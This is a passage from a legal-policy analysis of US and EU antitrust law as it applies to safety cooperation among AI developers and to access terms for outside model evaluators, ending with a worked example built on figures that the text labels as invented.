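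Congress has also exempted some information sharing from antitrust law through the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that exchange certain threat information or help each other for cybersecurity purposes. Congress passed the law 20 months after the agencies' 2014 statement, and Just Security cites this as evidence that the statement had not reassured companies enough. The law has an expiry date, and it lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress renewed it.

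### The Banks-Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, want a similar exemption for AI. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists six kinds of risk, including theft of a model by a hostile country, help with weapons of mass destruction, and loss of human control over a model. It would protect two kinds of conduct:

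1. Companies could exchange information or assistance about a listed risk, in good faith and exclusively for security purposes.
2. They could agree to delay or limit the release, development, testing or evaluation of AI, if their exclusive purpose was to reduce a listed risk. They would first have to tell the Justice Department which risk they had in mind and what they planned to restrict.

Under the bill, conduct can have an "exclusive" purpose even if an insubstantial part of it has another purpose. Companies that receive information would need internal controls to limit other uses of it. The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a company would have to prove in court that it had acted in good faith and for the right purpose. The bill would therefore defeat many private claims but would not prevent anyone from filing them. The attorney general could still obtain an injunction if the companies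 failed to prove their defence, or if their conduct was likely to increase the listed risks overall.

| What the companies do | Likely position under the bill |
|---|---|
| Share a method for detecting whether a model can help make a pathogen | Protected |
| Tell each other what they pay evaluators | Not protected, because the information clause does not permit exchanges of price or cost information |
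| Delay a model for 20 days so that outsiders can test it for cyberattack abilities | Protected if they notify the department first and can prove their purpose |
| Agree never to hire an evaluator that published a critical report | Very unlikely to be protected, because it serves no security purpose |
| Agree that no evaluator may have white-box access, to prevent theft of weights | Arguable |
| As evaluators, jointly refuse short jobs | Doubtful, because they also gain paid work |

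A weakness in the bill's drafting could let developers jointly deny evaluators white-box access. The second clause covers agreements that limit "testing, or evaluation", and theft of model weights is among the listed risks, so developers could present the denial as a security measure. The bill states that the first clause does not permit boycotts, price fixing or market division, but it includes no such statement about the second. To challenge the denial, evaluators would have to rely on the exclusive-purpose test and on evidence that the developers also wanted to avoid embarrassing reports.

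Outsiders might not even know about the agreement, because the bill would keep notices to the department confidential. The bill also sets no waiting period and no time limit on a joint delay. Felstead instead proposes amending the cooperative research law so that companies could limit output in response to a specific danger, through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. That would give outsiders a much better chance to object.

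The exemption changed during the summer. A June 2026 House draft (House Rules Committee, 2026) required notice to both the FTC and the attorney general. On 13 July, Schiff and Banks offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill (SA 6561, Congressional Record, 2026). It protected exchanges of information or assistance for coordinating delays. The bill they introduced ten days later protects the agreements themselves and requires notice only to the Justice Department.

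Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. Congress was still negotiating the final defence bill at the start of December. The separate House version, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), went to the Judiciary Committee. If neither bill passes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to introduce the exemption again.

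### The FRONTIER Act

A second bill would reduce the need for private agreements by making outside assessment compulsory. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues in July 2026. According to BillTrack50's summary, the act would require the largest developers to undergo continuing assessments by "independent verification organizations". A new under secretary of commerce would license those organisations, and the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict AI development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

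Under public licensing, the government would certify evaluators instead of the developers' planned authority. A rejected evaluator could then challenge a government decision rather than a vote by its customers' competitors. Private bodies could still write testing methods. Licensed evaluators would still compete with each other, so a common fee would carry the same antitrust risk as before.

The bill went to two House committees on 23 July. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could reach a floor vote in December. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, reported that by 1 December Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict, and would add audit requirements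 for AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats won both chambers in November, which probably improves her version's prospects relative to the original's.

### The dispute over a waiver

In his essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". In a footnote quoted by Holland & Knight, he also mentioned government mediation or antitrust waivers for coordination that would affect the pace of development. Permission to talk is a much smaller request than permission to agree on training limits. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026).

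At OpenAI, Altman had replied that the company need not wait for a waiver, and Lehane said he saw no need for one before OpenAI, Anthropic and Google talked about safety, The Indian Express reported. Amodei and Lehane could both be right, if the companies can lawfully talk about testing but not agree to slow down.

Ferguson, speaking for himself, said he was very alarmed when companies asked for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Regulation could keep new competitors out, and the exemption could then let the established companies stop competing with one another. Woodward thought existing law left enough room for safety cooperation.

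Two of their predecessors agreed that no exemption was necessary. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, argued that the law already deals with dangerous products and contains no exception for AI. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division in the same period, said that companies can make safe products without coordinating, and that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate safety work. But the agencies withdrew the collaboration guidelines while Khan and Kanter were in charge, which makes their assurances less reassuring to companies.

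Smaller developers had a more direct stake. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules for such an important technology while protected by a waiver. Cohere competes with those companies, but a testing rule designed for OpenAI or Google could also hurt a developer of its kind. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

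The best argument for a waiver is that company lawyers stop useful cooperation even where it may be legal. The Just Security article reports that employees of leading developers often say this off the record. It also quotes a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI predicting that cautious legal departments would allow ordinary employees hardly any contact with competitors.

Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had kept the forum's members from discussing how to counter distillation, in which one developer trains its model on the outputs of another's. He said they had been cautious even about discussing how to identify it.

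Meserole's account is on the record and concerns a specific conversation that did not happen, so it deserves more weight than anonymous complaints. But he represents companies that would benefit from an exemption. The Just Security article discloses that its writers had drafted their own proposal and advised the bill's sponsors. It also accepts that rivalry may explain some of the silence. Three of the forum's members had already been holding safety talks for weeks without a waiver when Lehane described the talks in September.

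Guidance and quick letters from the authorities would probably remove much of the fear of antitrust liability for exchanging information about technical dangers. They would not stop private lawsuits, which *Buist* has shown can arrive quickly, and that is a reasonable argument for a narrow statute on information sharing.

The evidence concerns engineers who cannot warn each other, so it does not extend easily to access terms. It does not show that antitrust law has kept any developer from giving evaluators more time or deeper access. Just Security offers one example closer to access terms. A recent executive order asks developers to give the government 30 days with a new model before release, and several companies might be willing to give more if their rivals did too. But the government could ask all of them for 60 days, which would avoid a private agreement.

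By contrast, the companies may have no legally secure way to agree on a joint slowdown without action by Congress. Ferguson and Gomez also have the most reason to worry about such an agreement, since the largest developers would be deciding together how fast their own market develops.

### Informal guidance from the European Commission

An American exemption would not protect an agreement that developers carry out in the EU. There, a standards body normally has to assess for itself whether its rules comply with competition law, but it can ask the European Commission for an informal guidance letter. Under a notice the Commission revised in 2022, the question must be new or unresolved, and an answer must be useful enough to justify the Commission's time. The Commission does not answer hypothetical questions, and it can decline a request. Access terms for AI evaluation would probably raise a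 new question.

A letter does not bind national authorities or courts, and the Commission can reopen the matter if the facts change. The Commission has indicated that it will not normally fine a company that relied on its letter in good faith. Customers or evaluators can still sue for damages, but they can recover only their actual losses, so a private lawsuit is less of a risk than in the United States.

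The Commission has used this procedure sparingly. In July 2025 it sent letters to the carmakers' negotiation group and to port terminal operators that wanted to buy electric equipment together and agree on minimum specifications. It can act faster in an emergency. In April 2020, within weeks of the first lockdowns, it gave makers of generic medicines a comfort letter for a plan to prevent hospital shortages.

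In theory the Commission can go further and formally decide that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement, which would also constrain national authorities and courts. The Commission received this power in 2004 but did not use it in the following two decades, so a standards body should not count on such a decision.

### When the law leaves firms no choice

EU competition law covers what companies do on their own initiative. In *Ladbroke Racing* (1997), the Court of Justice said that Article 101 does not apply if national law requires the anticompetitive conduct or removes any possibility of competing. Article 101 still applies if the law merely encourages the conduct or makes it easier.

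*Consorzio Industrie Fiammiferi* (2003) shows the limits of this defence. Italian law had required match manufacturers to join a consortium that divided production among them. The Court held that a national competition authority must set aside such a law if the law conflicts with EU law. The companies could not be punished for what the law had forced them to do before the authority set it aside, but they could be punished if they continued afterwards. They also remained responsible for anything they had agreed beyond what the law required.

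Even a regulator's approval may not protect against antitrust liability. Deutsche Telekom's prices left competitors too little margin to survive, and the company argued in its defense that the German regulator had approved its charges. In 2010 the Court of Justice upheld the Commission's fine because the company could still have adjusted its retail prices.

An AI developer could therefore use this defence if a law required every company to give evaluators exactly 20 days, but not if the law required adequate testing and left the details open. In that case, the developer could have chosen its own terms without consulting its rivals.

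### What the AI Act already requires

The AI Act mostly takes the second approach. Since August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026. The Act does not prescribe one set of contract terms for outside evaluators.

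Harmonised standards could eventually supply more detail. The Commission asks the European standards organisations to write a standard and then decides whether to publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Once the reference is published, a developer that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers. The developer may still choose another method, so the standard would not give it the defence of legal compulsion. Until such standards exist, developers can use the Code of Practice to show compliance.

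Several of the code's commitments overlap with what evaluators have been demanding.

| Term | What the code already provides | What a private body could usefully add |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Expected for models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator | An open list of evaluators and their specialities |
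| Time | At least 20 business days for most evaluations | Advice on which tests need longer |
| Depth | "Appropriate" access | Definitions such as the three access levels |
| Publication | For research after release, developers may not normally hold up findings for more than 30 business days | A model redaction clause for tests before release |
| Payment | Free access for some research after release, but no scale of fees | Nothing on fee levels |

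An association of evaluators therefore has less reason to threaten a boycott in Europe. If a developer that signed the code offers evaluators only five days, the association can publicize the discrepancy and report it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The developer must then explain itself to an authority that can fine it, and the evaluators have not agreed among themselves to refuse work.

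The code also makes a binding private rule harder to justify. An agreement to allow 20 days would add little to what each signatory has already promised the Commission, so it would probably fail the indispensability condition. An agreement that extended outside tests to models the code exempts would have a better chance of meeting that condition.

Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must satisfy the Act in some other way. To check whether they have, the Commission may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. An evaluator working for the Commission would not have to negotiate access with the developer.

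## A worked example under US and EU law

Suppose six firms that evaluate frontier models, the most capable AI models, set up an Access Terms Association. The association is fictional, and so is every number in this section about its members, its customers and their market. The legal limits and penalties are real. The association's standard has four terms:

1. An evaluator gets 30 working days with a model before release.
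2. It gets a version of the model without safeguards.
3. It may publish its findings, and the developer may redact only trade secrets and details that would help an attacker.
4. It charges at least $10,000 a day.

| Invented figure | Value |
|---|---|
| Yearly revenue from outside evaluation of frontier models | $50 million |
| The six members' part of it, which is their only income | $30 million (60%) |
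| Days the six sell each year | 3,000, of which American developers buy 2,250 and European ones 750 |
| Daily rate without the minimum fee | $8,000 |
| The smallest member's sales | 200 days, or $2 million (4%) |
| Exchange rate | $1 = €1 |

The legal result depends on how the association uses the standard. In the answers below, high confidence means that courts or authorities have already decided a very similar issue, and moderate confidence means that a good lawyer could plausibly win for the other side.

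### Voluntary terms

The association publishes the terms as recommendations. Each member negotiates alone, may accept less, and does not have to explain why.

An American claimant would struggle to prove any agreement on the three non-price terms, because *Twombly* rejected a complaint that relied mainly on parallel conduct. If the claimant did prove one, the court would apply the rule of reason and look at how members behaved. Two members regularly accepting 15 days would be good evidence that members are free to depart from the recommendation. AMTSO got NSS Labs' complaint dismissed partly because its standard was also voluntary. The association's best defence is that customers can compare reports more easily when evaluators start from the same list.

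In the EU, the recommendation would count as a decision by an association, as a recommendation did in *Verband der Sachversicherer*. But under the Commission's Horizontal Guidelines, the three terms would probably not restrict competition if all evaluators could help write them and anyone could ignore them. The 30-day term needs the most care because it partly defines the product and goes beyond the Code of Practice's 20 days. The three terms are very likely lawful under both US and EU law.

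The fee is a problem even as a recommendation. In *United States v. National Association of Real Estate Boards* (1950), the Supreme Court held a real estate board's standard commission rates unlawful even though the board did not penalise members who charged less. In 2004 the European Commission fined the Belgian architects' association €100,000 for recommending minimum fees. The association in this example should therefore leave the fee out of even a voluntary standard.

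### A joint refusal on the non-price terms

Suppose the members now agree to refuse any developer that rejects the first three terms, but each sets its own fee. An American court would probably apply the rule of reason, because the members are not excluding a competitor or fixing a price. It might shorten the inquiry by skipping a detailed market study, as the Supreme Court did in *Indiana Federation of Dentists* when it condemned a joint refusal to supply X-rays.

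Much would depend on whether a refused developer could buy evaluations elsewhere. Evaluators outside the association sell 2,000 days of evaluation a year. A large developer that needs 500 days would have to buy a quarter of their current sales, and those evaluators may not have the right specialists. If the developer has to postpone a release, it has clear evidence of harm.

Some of the three terms are easier to defend than others. A right to publish makes a report more credible to customers, and *California Dental* left room for restrictions that help customers judge quality. Access to the version without safeguards lets evaluators measure what a model can do if someone defeats them. The 30-day minimum is harder to defend because it also raises the price of the smallest job. A developer would compare it to *Superior Court Trial Lawyers*, in which a boycott for higher pay was illegal per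 se.

The developer could also question whether longer tests are worth the money. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is hard to ensure results mean much outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford, said broader evaluations introduce more sources of variance. The association would answer that difficult measurements take longer, but it would need evidence that labeling short reports would not have been enough.

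In the EU, an authority would probably have to prove harmful effects, though it might argue that members restricted competition by object because they jointly limited supply. The members who refused hold 60 per cent of the market, so the authority could probably prove effects. The members would then have trouble showing that the refusal was indispensable. They could raise the *Wouters* defence for the publication term, though its chances are uncertain.

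Confidence is moderate in both systems that the 30-day refusal is unlawful. A refusal limited to the publication term could go either way.

### A joint refusal to work below the fee

The members keep the joint refusal and extend it to any job that pays less than $10,000 a day. An American claimant now needs little evidence beyond the wording of the fee clause. A court would apply the per se rule and would not consider whether $10,000 was reasonable or whether cheap evaluations were dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected the same safety argument for bridges and buildings in *Professional Engineers*.

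The members' remaining defences concern whether the law applies to them. They could argue that they are nonprofits, but *Brown University* applied the Sherman Act to nonprofit universities. They could claim the labour exemption, but *Columbia River Packers* denied it to fishermen selling a product. One member might still avoid liability if it could prove that it never joined the agreement.

EU law would treat the fee as a restriction by object, like the French farmers' minimum prices for beef. The evaluators could claim the Article 101(3) exemption, but they would almost certainly fail to show that better testing required a common price. Their most useful argument would be that the court should sever the fee clause and let the other terms stand. The fee is very likely unlawful under both US and EU law.

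### Developers control the certificate

In the last version, three large developers control the association's board, which certifies evaluators. Business customers that account for 70 per cent of spending on AI models buy only models that a certified evaluator has tested. A fourth developer publishes its weights and uses two small evaluators, neither of which the board certifies.

An American court would probably start with the rule of reason. The fourth developer could ask for the per se rule under *Northwest Wholesale*, because the founders have market power and the certificate has become essential for most sales. It could also cite *Radiant Burners*, the case about the gas association's seal of approval.

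The fourth developer's competitors are behind the refusal, which also gives the developer an argument that X lacked against the advertisers. The association could be liable too, as ASME was in *Hydrolevel* for a misleading answer that its volunteers wrote.

The board's best defence would be that both evaluators failed a test it had published in advance and applied to everyone. An email about slowing down open-weight releases would badly damage that defence. Without such an email, a court could accept a plausible security reason, so we can be only moderately confident that the refusal is unlawful in the United States.

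The antitrust risk is high in the EU if the board has no published, objective criteria. *International Skating Union* treated approval powers without adequate controls as a restriction by object, and the *Wouters* defence is not available for such restrictions. A refusal based on a fair test could still be lawful.

Disclosing who controls the board would not solve the problem. Bak-Coleman makes a similar objection to AEF-1, which requires disclosure of competitor ownership but does not expressly bar competitor control. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter goes further, saying frontier AI companies should not own or govern embedded evaluators. A certifying body could apply the same condition to its own board.

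### The results side by side

| Version | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary terms, no fee | Rule of reason, if there is an agreement at all. Lawful; high confidence | Probably no restriction if drafting is open. Lawful; high confidence |
| Voluntary terms with a recommended fee | Per se rule if members agreed to recommend it. Probably unlawful; moderate confidence | Restriction by object. Unlawful; high confidence |
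| Joint refusal on non-price terms | Rule of reason, perhaps shortened. 30-day term probably unlawful; moderate confidence | Probably restriction by effect. 30-day term probably fails on indispensability; moderate confidence |
| Joint refusal below the fee | Per se rule. Unlawful; high confidence | Restriction by object, exemption very unlikely. Unlawful; high confidence |
| Developers withhold certificates | Rule of reason, possibly per se. Probably unlawful; moderate confidence | Restriction by object without objective criteria. Unlawful; high confidence |

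### What the fee could cost in the United States

The U.S. Code lets anyone whose business or property is harmed by an antitrust violation recover three times the loss, plus the cost of the suit and a reasonable lawyer's fee. The federal government can also claim triple damages, so an agency that bought evaluations at the fixed fee could sue as a developer could. A foreign government can usually recover only its actual loss.

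Suppose the minimum fee lasts two years and developers buy as many days as they would have bought at $8,000. American developers overpay by $2,000 a day:

- Loss: 2,250 days × $2,000 × 2 years = $9 million
- Damages: $9 million × 3 = $27 million

The sum leaves out European developers. The Sherman Act generally does not cover foreign trade other than imports unless the conduct has a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect on American commerce, and that effect gives rise to the claim.

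The damages statute does not mention joint liability, but courts hold each participant in an antitrust conspiracy liable for the whole amount. In *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a participant who pays cannot recover a share from the others. The smallest member, with revenue of $2 million a year, could therefore owe all $27 million.

Members have a strong reason to settle early, because courts deduct settlements after tripling the loss. If two members settle for $3 million in total, the other four still face $24 million. If courts deducted the $3 million before tripling, the four would face $18 million.

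The 2004 Act would not reduce these damages, because it protects neither price setting nor companies that benefit directly from the standard. Under the U.S. Code, an evaluator's employee who volunteers on a drafting committee can be worse off than the association's full-time staff.

Price fixing is also a crime. As of June 2026, the Sherman Act sets maximum penalties of $100 million for a company, and $1 million and ten years in prison for an individual (U.S. Code, *Trusts, etc., in restraint of trade illegal; penalty*). The Act's definition of "person" includes associations, so prosecutors could charge the association as well as its members.

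The Justice Department normally brings criminal charges only for price fixing, bid rigging and market division. Of the refusals described here, only the one with a minimum fee carries a serious criminal risk. Fines would probably be far below the maximum. Federal sentencing guidelines set the starting figure at 20 per cent of a company's affected sales. The smallest member's sales to American developers over two years total $3 million, so its starting figure is $600,000 before the judge adjusts it.

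### What the fee could cost in the EU

The European Commission's *Fines for breaking EU Competition Law* (2021) explains how the Commission calculates a fine. The Commission takes a percentage of a company's yearly sales of the affected product, usually 15 to 20 per cent for cartels, and multiplies it by the number of years the infringement lasted. For cartels it adds 15 to 25 per cent of one year's sales as a deterrent, even if the cartel was short. It can then raise the fine, for example for repeat offenders, or lower it if a company played a limited part.

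When an association's infringement relates to its members' activities, the relevant sales are generally the members' sales added together, according to Competition Policy International (2021). The six members sell 750 days a year to European developers for €7.5 million. At 16 per cent for both steps, the association's fine would be:

- Basic amount: €7.5 million × 16% × 2 years = €2.4 million
- Extra deterrent: €7.5 million × 16% = €1.2 million
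- Total: €3.6 million

The EU's fining regulation (EUR-Lex, 2009) then caps a company's fine at 10 per cent of its total worldwide turnover in the preceding business year. If the association's only income were €600,000 in membership fees, a cap based on its own turnover would limit the fine to €60,000. But because the minimum fee concerns the members' own business, the cap is 10 per cent of the combined turnover of the members active on the affected market, which reduces the fine from €3.6 million to €3 million.

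The association cannot pay the fine from membership fees, so it would have to ask its members for contributions. If they did not pay in time, the Commission could demand the money from companies whose representatives sat on the association's decision-making bodies and then, if necessary, from other members active on the market. No member would have to pay more than 10 per cent of its own turnover, which for the smallest member is €200,000.

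A member can avoid these payments if it shows that it did not carry out the decision and either did not know of it or actively distanced itself from it before the investigation began. An evaluator that votes against the fee should therefore put its objection in writing and keep setting its own rates.

The rule for associations does not cover every organisation with members. *Cooperative organizations can be held liable and fined* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2025) reports that Conserve Italia, a farming cooperative, unsuccessfully challenged the Commission for treating it as an undertaking and using its own consolidated turnover in setting its fine, instead of that of the farms that supplied it. If the Access Terms Association sold evaluations itself, it could similarly be fined as a business.

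Because so few European sales are involved, a national authority might take the case instead. *Fines and Periodic Penalty Payments*, a chapter of the EU's 2019 directive on national competition authorities, requires member states to set the maximum fine at 10 per cent of worldwide turnover or higher, and has a similar rule for associations. EU fines are not criminal penalties, though some member states prosecute individuals under national law.

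#### Private claims in Europe

Fines go into the EU's general budget, as the European Commission explains, so developers that overpaid would have to sue for compensation. *Directive 2014/104/EU* entitles them to their actual loss, lost profit and interest, but not to multiple damages. The European developers' loss is 750 days × €2,000 × 2 years, or €3 million before interest.

The directive presumes that cartels cause harm, so claimants don't have to prove that they do. Its definition of a cartel includes coordination between competitors on "other trading conditions" as well as prices. Developers who prove an infringement could therefore argue that the presumption also covers the joint refusal on non-price terms. They would still need evidence of how much they lost, though a national court may estimate the amount if precise proof is practically impossible.

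Each infringer is liable for the whole loss, but unlike in the United States, one that pays can recover a contribution from the others. A small or medium-sized company with less than 5 per cent of the market can instead owe compensation only to its own direct and indirect customers. This exception applies if joint liability would destroy the company's viability and make its assets worthless, and the company did not lead the cartel, press others to join or break competition law before. The smallest member, with 4 per cent, might qualify. Its customers' loss is 50 days × €2,000 × 2 years, or €200,000.

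Claimants can also seek evidence before they sue for damages. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Actions for damages for infringements of the competition law provisions* (2026) describes a January 2026 ruling on the hotel company Meliá. A Portuguese consumer association wanted Meliá's documents to prepare a possible damages claim, and the Court confirmed that the directive's disclosure rules apply at that stage. The claimant must still show that its claim is plausible.

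| Exposure from two years of the minimum fee (invented figures) | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' loss | $9 million | €3 million |
| Total damages | $27 million plus legal costs | €3 million plus interest |
| Most the smallest member could owe in damages | $27 million, with no contribution from others | €200,000 plus interest if the small-company exception applies |
| Fine | Starts at about $600,000 for the smallest member | €3 million for the association |
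| Prison for individuals | Up to ten years | None under EU law |

### Redrafting the minimum-fee version

The members could keep much of the standard's guidance for developers and readers if they gave up their promises to one another. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter is a useful model because its conditions describe what frontier AI companies "should" do without committing evaluators to refuse work.

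| Original clause | Redrafted clause | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| "No member shall accept fewer than 30 working days." | "We recommend 30 working days for a full evaluation. Each member decides what to accept and reports how long it had." | Developers can still buy short tests, and readers can see that they were short |
| "No member shall test a model without access to a version that has no safeguards." | "Each report states whether the evaluator had such a version and, if not, which tests it could not run." | The report describes the gap, and the evaluator can still do useful work |
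| "No member shall accept redactions beyond trade secrets and details useful to attackers." | "We recommend these limits. Each report states who could redact it, on what grounds, and whether they did." | Each member decides whether to accept a broader clause |
| "No member shall charge less than $10,000 a day." | "The association does not collect, discuss or recommend fees, discounts or payment in kind." | Members compete on price again |
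| "The association negotiates for all members." | "Each member negotiates alone. The association publishes a model contract with alternative clauses." | Members still save drafting time |
| "Members shall not work for a developer that rejects these terms. The association shall expel any member that does." | "Members do not tell each other which jobs they will refuse. The association may discipline a member only for misreporting its conditions." | The penalty protects accurate reports and no longer punishes a member for making a deal |

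To meet the 2004 Act's balance requirement and stay within the European safe harbour, the association should also let other evaluators, developers and people who rely on the reports help write the recommendations.

New wording will not protect members that keep coordinating in private. Commission inspectors may search a company's computers as well as its offices, and Mondaq's *A New Dawn For Dawn Raids* calls the digital search the most revealing part of most raids. A message such as "we're all still holding at ten, right?" would be more damaging than the old clause, because it would show that members knew the rule was a problem.

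The members also remain liable after the redraft for the two years in which they enforced the fee. They should tell developers that the fee no longer applies and reopen contracts they signed under it. Under the Commission's leniency policy, the first member to report a secret cartel with sufficient evidence can avoid the fine completely, and the next can get a reduction of up to 50 per cent. If the six had agreed the fee in secret, each would have a reason to go to the Commission before the others.

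### The bargaining strength the members lose

The most obvious loss is money. If rates fall back to $8,000 a day, the six members together earn $6 million less a year for the same 3,000 days. The smallest loses $400,000, a fifth of its revenue.

Without the joint refusal, the members also lose leverage over a developer that rejects their terms. Suppose a developer offers only ten days, and each of the six members has an independent 70 per cent chance of turning the offer down. The chance that all six refuse is 0.7 to the sixth power, or about 12 per cent. The developer therefore has about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one willing member, even before it asks evaluators outside the association. Under the joint refusal, none of the six would have accepted.

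A developer that wants a credible report may still offer 30 days, because readers will otherwise see that it gave only 10. That pressure depends on customers, insurers or regulators reading the report and caring about the difference.

Acting alone also leaves each member more exposed to retaliation. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 cannot stop a developer from using future access to influence a current evaluation, because an evaluator may fear that it will lose the next invitation if its report is critical. A promise by all six to stop working for a developer that punished one of them would have offered some protection, but it would be another joint refusal. Under the redrafted rules, the association can keep a public record of which evaluators each developer has used and when it stopped using them. The record may embarrass a developer that drops its critics, but those evaluators will still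 lose the income.
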